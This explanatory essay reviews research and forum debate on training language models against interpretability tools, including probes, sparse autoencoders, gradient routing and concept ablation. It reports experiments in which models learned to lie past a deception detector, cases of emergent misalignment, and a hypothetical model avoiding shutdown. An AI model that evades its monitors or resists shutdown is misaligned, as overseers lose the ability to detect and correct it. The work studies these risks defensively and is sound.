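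Byrnes soon added the correction that rewards can still reinforce an undetected deceptive plan if the system happens to try it. The system might also reach such a plan in stages, if a plan partway there earns a slightly better reward. He still considers the design much less obviously doomed, because rewards can't directly create an undetectable plan in the belief system. He also admits that human compassion is less reliable in practice than it seems in theory.

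One commenter suggested that developers could approximate this separation in a neural network with gradient routing, a technique that controls which weights each training signal can change. Rewards based on interpretability would update only the weights responsible for desires. But nobody knows whether a language model has such weights, or how to create them without making it less capable. The commenter also asked whether developers would have to build in the separation during the first phase of training, and whether the model might still learn to evade the tool more indirectly.

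### What it costs to hide

Another forum writer argued that whether training on a tool works depends on how much of its own thinking a model must damage to conceal something. If concealment does little damage and the unwanted trait is useful, training will favour concealment. For example, the writer would not trust a linear probe to stop a model from avoiding shutdown if the model had learned that staying on helps it achieve its goals. A tool that captured the deeper structure of the model's reasoning might work better, especially if the developer used it early to prevent bad habits. The writer would ask anyone who trains on a tool why the feature it measures is harder to change than the misbehaviour, and expected almost nobody to have an answer.

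Under the reward scheme in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, a model that could reliably evade the detector would gain 1 point per answer by lying. Honesty would score higher only if evading the detector lost the model more than that through worse performance elsewhere. In the example of the two activations, evasion doesn't reduce performance at all, because the second activation already carries the information.

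For training on a tool to work, moving information out of the tool's view must itself put the model at a disadvantage. Needing the information for other tasks isn't enough. A reader suggested to Byrnes that compassion is robust because people need an accurate picture of others' feelings for many purposes, but Byrnes replied that the accurate picture could survive in a form the tool no longer sees. One proposal is to refit the probe continually and let gradients pass through the fitting, so that the model gains nothing by shifting a lie to another linear direction. The model could still hide the lie in a form that no linear probe can read, but the proposal's author expected that to be harder to learn.

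### Keeping an untrained copy

Under a different forum proposal, developers would keep a copy of the model from before it was trained on a tool, since that training may spoil the tool. They would run their evaluations on the old copy, trust the new one no more than the old, and release both equally widely. The old copy would remain as easy to inspect as before. For high-stakes work, developers could run the two side by side, and the new copy might obstruct the old one's bad plans if it behaved at least somewhat better.

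The proposal forbids any training for capabilities during or after the training on the tool. Its author compares alternating between the two to natural selection: the tool removes the misbehaviour it can detect, capability training produces more, and after many rounds the misbehaviour that remains is the kind that is hardest to detect. With a single round at the end, no later capability training could produce more of it. However, even one round consists of many updates, and the model could learn evasion within it. Testing the old copy is also a reliable safeguard only if training on the tool never makes a model worse, because otherwise the tests could miss a new fault. And a company that caught the old copy misbehaving would have to shut down both copies, which the author doubted companies would do.

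A developer can't follow both this advice and Hubinger's. Hubinger wants the tool to act throughout training, before deception develops, while the forum writer wants it kept out until the end so that the model doesn't learn to evade it. The choice depends on whether a model learns deception or evasion more readily.

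## The case for using internals in training now, and what experiments show

Neel Nanda thinks questions like this one need experiments. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he calls for research into whether the benefits of training frontier models on their internals would outweigh the harm. He doesn't know, for example, whether the method would let developers do anything they can't easily do already, and he doesn't recommend that companies start using it on frontier models.

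Since all training optimizes some proxy for good behaviour, Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour and forbid it on internals. Some goals may also be much easier to specify in terms of a model's internals. A developer may want a model to refuse a harmful request because it is harmful, and not because the model suspects that somebody is watching. Both motives produce the same refusal, so a reward for refusing can't favour one over the other, but a reward that used a tool to detect the suspicion could.

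A mistake would also be hardest to notice in such cases. If the developer can't distinguish the two motives by behaviour, they can't use behaviour to tell whether training changed the motive or only the tool's reading of it. They would need a second internal tool to check.

Nanda expects the danger to depend on the goal of the training. He sees little harm in using internals to train a model to write tidier code or adapt to a user's culture, since this probably wouldn't affect anyone's ability to audit the model. Training against reward hacking worries him more, because it might make deception in general harder to detect.

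### When gradient descent has an easier option

Gradient descent generally favors the solution that is easiest to learn. If a model can do well on its task only by defeating the developer's intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. But if the model could also do well in a way the developer approves of, the intervention only has to be harder to defeat than that approved solution is to learn. Nanda considers this much easier to achieve. He therefore expects the most from methods that influence how a model generalizes when the training data are consistent with both good and bad generalizations.

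For the same reason, Nanda worries about refitting a probe during training. Each new representation that evades the probe does so only until the next refit, so training increasingly favours representations that no simple probe can read.

A skeptical commenter asked why, if a new linear probe can still find a concept after the model moves it once, we should expect the next move to be any worse. Nanda replied that repeatedly refitting the probe puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable". The evidence so far doesn't clearly support him. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, continually updated probes worked better than a frozen one, and new probes still worked after training.

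### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, has the most ambitious plan for using internals in training. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes current practice as guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data and try again. Goodfire wants to see what each training example would teach a model and let developers choose which of those lessons the model learns.

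Its illustration is a text that does basic arithmetic in the style of a pirate. Training on many such texts makes a model better at arithmetic, but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two effects, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at once. Researchers or other models then label the features. For each feature *k*, Goodfire computes

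effect on feature k = average over tokens of z × (d · g)

where *z* is how active the feature is, *d* is its direction in the space of activations, and *g* is the gradient with respect to the activations. A large value indicates that the example bears strongly on that feature. A developer could then ask for the arithmetic without the pirate.

Goodfire reports that removing the pirate directions from the gradient fails. The text is full of pirate-speak, so the model needs the concept to predict it, and training finds another way to represent it. Goodfire's rule is therefore not to work against gradient descent. One of the methods that inspired the company is gradient routing, which a commenter suggested for Byrnes's design. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) apply it to cheating. When a monitor detects a cheat, they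 confine the resulting update to a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. This works with gradient descent and could prevent even cheats that the monitor missed. However, they tested only small models, and their monitors used the model's outputs, not its activations.

One critic objected that breaking a gradient into labelled parts helps only if developers can identify every part and interpret it correctly. Otherwise the selection pressure moves into the parts they don't understand.

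Tom McGrath, Goodfire's co-founder and chief scientist, responds to the wider worry about spoiling the tools by proposing that developers train with one set and test with another. Tools used in training have to use little compute because they run constantly. Thorough testing is needed only once, before release, so it can use slower and more powerful methods. McGrath is most hopeful about automated agents that investigate a model's internals. He concedes that tools that share assumptions about how models represent concepts could fail together, and that all the proposed solutions are still hypothetical. He told critics that he would endorse these techniques for a risky frontier training run only if there were a strong solution to this problem.

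Goodfire, a venture-funded company, has a commercial interest in whether models are trained on interpretability tools. One critic described its whole value proposition as measuring misalignment and training against the measurement. McGrath replied that this is only one of several directions, and that leading AI laboratories would make terrible customers because they are few and could easily build the techniques themselves. But he declined to promise never to sell to them, saying Goodfire might want to offer them monitoring tools or methods for problems such as hallucination (stating false things as fact). Goodfire's favourable results therefore especially need outside replication.

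### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning looks similar to the method that failed on the pirate. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) used it to try to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad behaviour starts to misbehave much more widely. For example, models trained to write insecure code also began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, including recommendations of self-harm.

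The researchers first fine-tuned a model on insecure code in the ordinary way and compared its activations with those of the original. They used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to find the main directions in which the activations had changed. Then they read texts that scored high or low on each direction and picked out those that seemed to represent misaligned concepts, such as violence or illegal activity. They didn't need any examples of misaligned answers. Finally, they went back to the original model and trained it again with those directions removed. For a single direction *v* of length 1, the formula is

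h′ = h − (v · h)v

The second term is the part of the activations that lies along *v*. Subtracting it prevents later layers from using it, and backpropagation through the same formula removes the matching part of the gradient. After training, the researchers ran the model without the subtraction.

The method made misaligned answers 18 times rarer in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and 6 times rarer in a Mistral model with 24 billion. Both models still learned to write insecure code. Models that trained on fewer examples were much more misaligned for the same amount of insecure code, so the method didn't work merely by making the models learn less. Directions the researchers chose by reading also worked better than random ones.

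Nanda, who co-wrote the paper, cites it as some support for his argument about easier options. That seems fair, and his argument also explains why this method could work where the pirate one failed. Predicting pirate-speak requires a concept of it, whereas a model can write insecure code without being broadly malicious.

The method depends heavily on finding the right directions. In the earlier example of two activations, a lie changes both from 0 to 3. Removing the first activation turns (3, 3) into (0, 3), and later layers can still detect the lie from the second. Casademunt and colleagues acknowledge that a model might get around their projections in a similar way or learn something else harmful that nobody anticipated. Choosing the directions also takes a lot of manual work. Where examples of good behaviour are available, they think training on those would probably prevent emergent misalignment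 more effectively.

Later tests made it less clear why the method works. A commenter suspected that setting a direction to zero might accidentally push the activations towards misalignment. The model would then have less misalignment left to learn, as in the third method of the first section, which supplies a trait during training and removes it afterwards. Casademunt tested this by changing the activations in the same way but letting gradients through. This worked almost as well as the full method in one model but didn't reduce misalignment at all in the other. Blocking only the gradients failed in the first model but recovered most of the benefit in the second. Casademunt was "still somewhat confused" about the difference. A developer therefore can't assume that if the method works on one model, it will work on another for the same reason.

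Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, provide an independent test of whether the pressure moves elsewhere. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features that could cause emergent misalignment in a normal model when strengthened and reduce it in a misaligned model when weakened. (For a few features, the directions were reversed.) They then penalized a new model for moving these features the wrong way:

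total loss = task loss + λ × sum of max(0, z − z₀)²

Here *z* is a feature's activation in the model being trained and *z*₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original. The formula applies to features that rise with misalignment, and for the others the sign of the difference flips. Unlike the projection, this penalty allows the model to use the features as much as the original did.

The models trained on incorrect advice about subjects such as money and health, or on vulnerable code. Across six such domains, a strong penalty reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93%, with little loss on the narrow task. But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. The critic of Goodfire was right that training pressure can shift to another route, and an easier option doesn't protect the intervention forever.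 The new route was still partly readable, however. When the researchers repeated their search on the misaligned model, they found more features in the same layer that influenced the behaviour, and penalizing both sets kept misalignment consistently lower.

### Probes as rewards for correcting errors

*Features as Rewards*, by Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, is the company's main published example of training on probes. They wanted to reduce hallucinations in Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT. Checking facts with a large model and web search is accurate but expensive, so they trained probes to predict the verdicts Gemini 2.5 Pro reached using web search.

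One probe locates factual claims in Gemma's answers, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model maintains, retracts or corrects it in a separate conversation. Further probes grade the retractions and corrections. These probes run on a frozen copy of the original Gemma during training, and the reward multiplies their score by ratings for legibility and relevance. Computing rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini.

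The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. The reduction has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less by itself | 10 |
| Seeing corrections inserted into its answer makes the model more careful in the rest of it | 35 |
| The corrections and retractions resolve false claims | 13 |

So most of the improvement requires the probes to keep running after training. To reach 58%, the system also wrote 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim and used the reward probes to choose among them, but the reduction was only slightly smaller without this step. Even without training, Gemma achieved a reduction of roughly 30% when Prasad and colleagues gave it the monitoring probes and inserted its corrections. The 10 points are the clearest measure of how training on the probes changed the model's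 ordinary answers. The model made about 63 factual claims per answer both before and after training, so the improvement didn't come from saying less.

To check for evasion, the researchers also ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations instead of the frozen copy's. The probes were just as good at choosing successful corrections. This is encouraging, but training had never rewarded the model for changing those activations, so the test was fairly weak. Prasad and colleagues say that more optimization might still lead to evasion. They also evaluated the model with the same prompts and fact-checking tools they had used to label the probes' training data. They checked many labels by hand, but an error shared by both stages could still make the results look better than they are.

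### A lie detector that influences preferences

In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, unlike Goodfire's, the model could gain from the behaviour that the probe was supposed to prevent. With their rewards of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie, and a detector that catches a fraction *p* of lies, the average lie earns

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

This exceeds the reward for honesty only if *p* is below one third, so a model that can't tell which lies the detector will miss should become honest even with a mediocre detector. But an undetected lie earns 2 whatever the value of *p*, so a model that learns to tell only undetected lies earns the most.

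The researchers turned these rewards into preferences between a truthful answer and a lie. With rewards *T* and *D*, a rater chooses the lie with probability

e^D / (e^D + e^T)

Cundy and Gleave's formula and rewards give a probability of 73% for an undetected lie, which matches the figure they state. For a detected lie they state 5%, but the same formula and rewards give 12%. (A reward of −2 would give about 5%.) The discrepancy doesn't change which answers the raters tend to prefer.

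The experiments used two algorithms to train Llama models. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and training makes the responses with above-average reward for that group more likely. In DPO (direct preference optimization), the model learns from existing pairs of preferred and rejected responses and writes none of its own during training.

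Models trained with GRPO often learned to evade the detector. When the detector caught fewer than about 70–75% of lies, the trained models lied in more than 85% of their answers, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of these lies. In one run, the detector caught 57% of the original lies, so the average lie would have received a reward of only 0.29, yet the trained model lied 93% of the time. With a detector that caught 95%, the trained model lied 8% of the time. Under DPO, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration, because GRPO lets a model try many answers and discover which ones escape detection. But DPO usually produces a less capable model.

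A strong KL penalty, which keeps the model close to an honest reference model, also reduced deception. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as the researchers strengthened the penalty. When they weakened it enough, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. Cundy and Gleave recommend a strong penalty, a detection rate above 90%, training algorithms that explore less, and a separate monitor that is not used in training.

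These conditions may be hard to meet at a frontier laboratory. Raising the detection rate from about 68% to 91% increased false alarms from 0.1% to 1% of honest answers. Developers of reasoning models have also been using weaker KL penalties. More worryingly, the honesty seen with good detectors may have depended partly on a weakness elsewhere in the training. GRPO got its rewards from a reward model trained on the labelled examples, few of which were undetected lies. Cundy and Gleave suspect that this model failed to learn that such lies earned high rewards, and they expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn this. More accurate reward models generally led to more deception. The experiment also used only one dataset and simulated raters, so the exact thresholds probably won't apply elsewhere.

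### Comparing the designs

The three design choices from the first section don't explain the difference between the two probe experiments:

| | Gradients through the tool | Activations the tool reads | Refitting during training | Other reward for the unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casademunt and colleagues | Blocked along the chosen directions | The model in training | No | None for broad misalignment |
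| Prasad and colleagues | No | A frozen copy of the original | No | None for hallucination |
| Cundy and Gleave | No | The original model | No | Yes, for undetected lies |

Cundy and Gleave made the same three choices as Prasad and colleagues. Both teams chose the option that sounds safer, at least for gradients and for whose activations the tool reads, but only Cundy and Gleave found widespread evasion. Although the detector read the original model's activations, the model in training could still evade it by writing different text.

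The most likely explanation is the difference in rewards shown in the last column. Cundy and Gleave rewarded the model for lying whenever the lie went undetected, whereas Prasad and colleagues' model gained nothing extra from a false claim unless it fooled the graders. This fits Nanda's argument, but the comparison can't prove it because the experiments also differed in their models, tasks and algorithms. Prasad and colleagues hope to apply their method to sycophancy next. If human raters also reward flattery during that training, the model will have an incentive much like the one in Cundy and Gleave's experiment.
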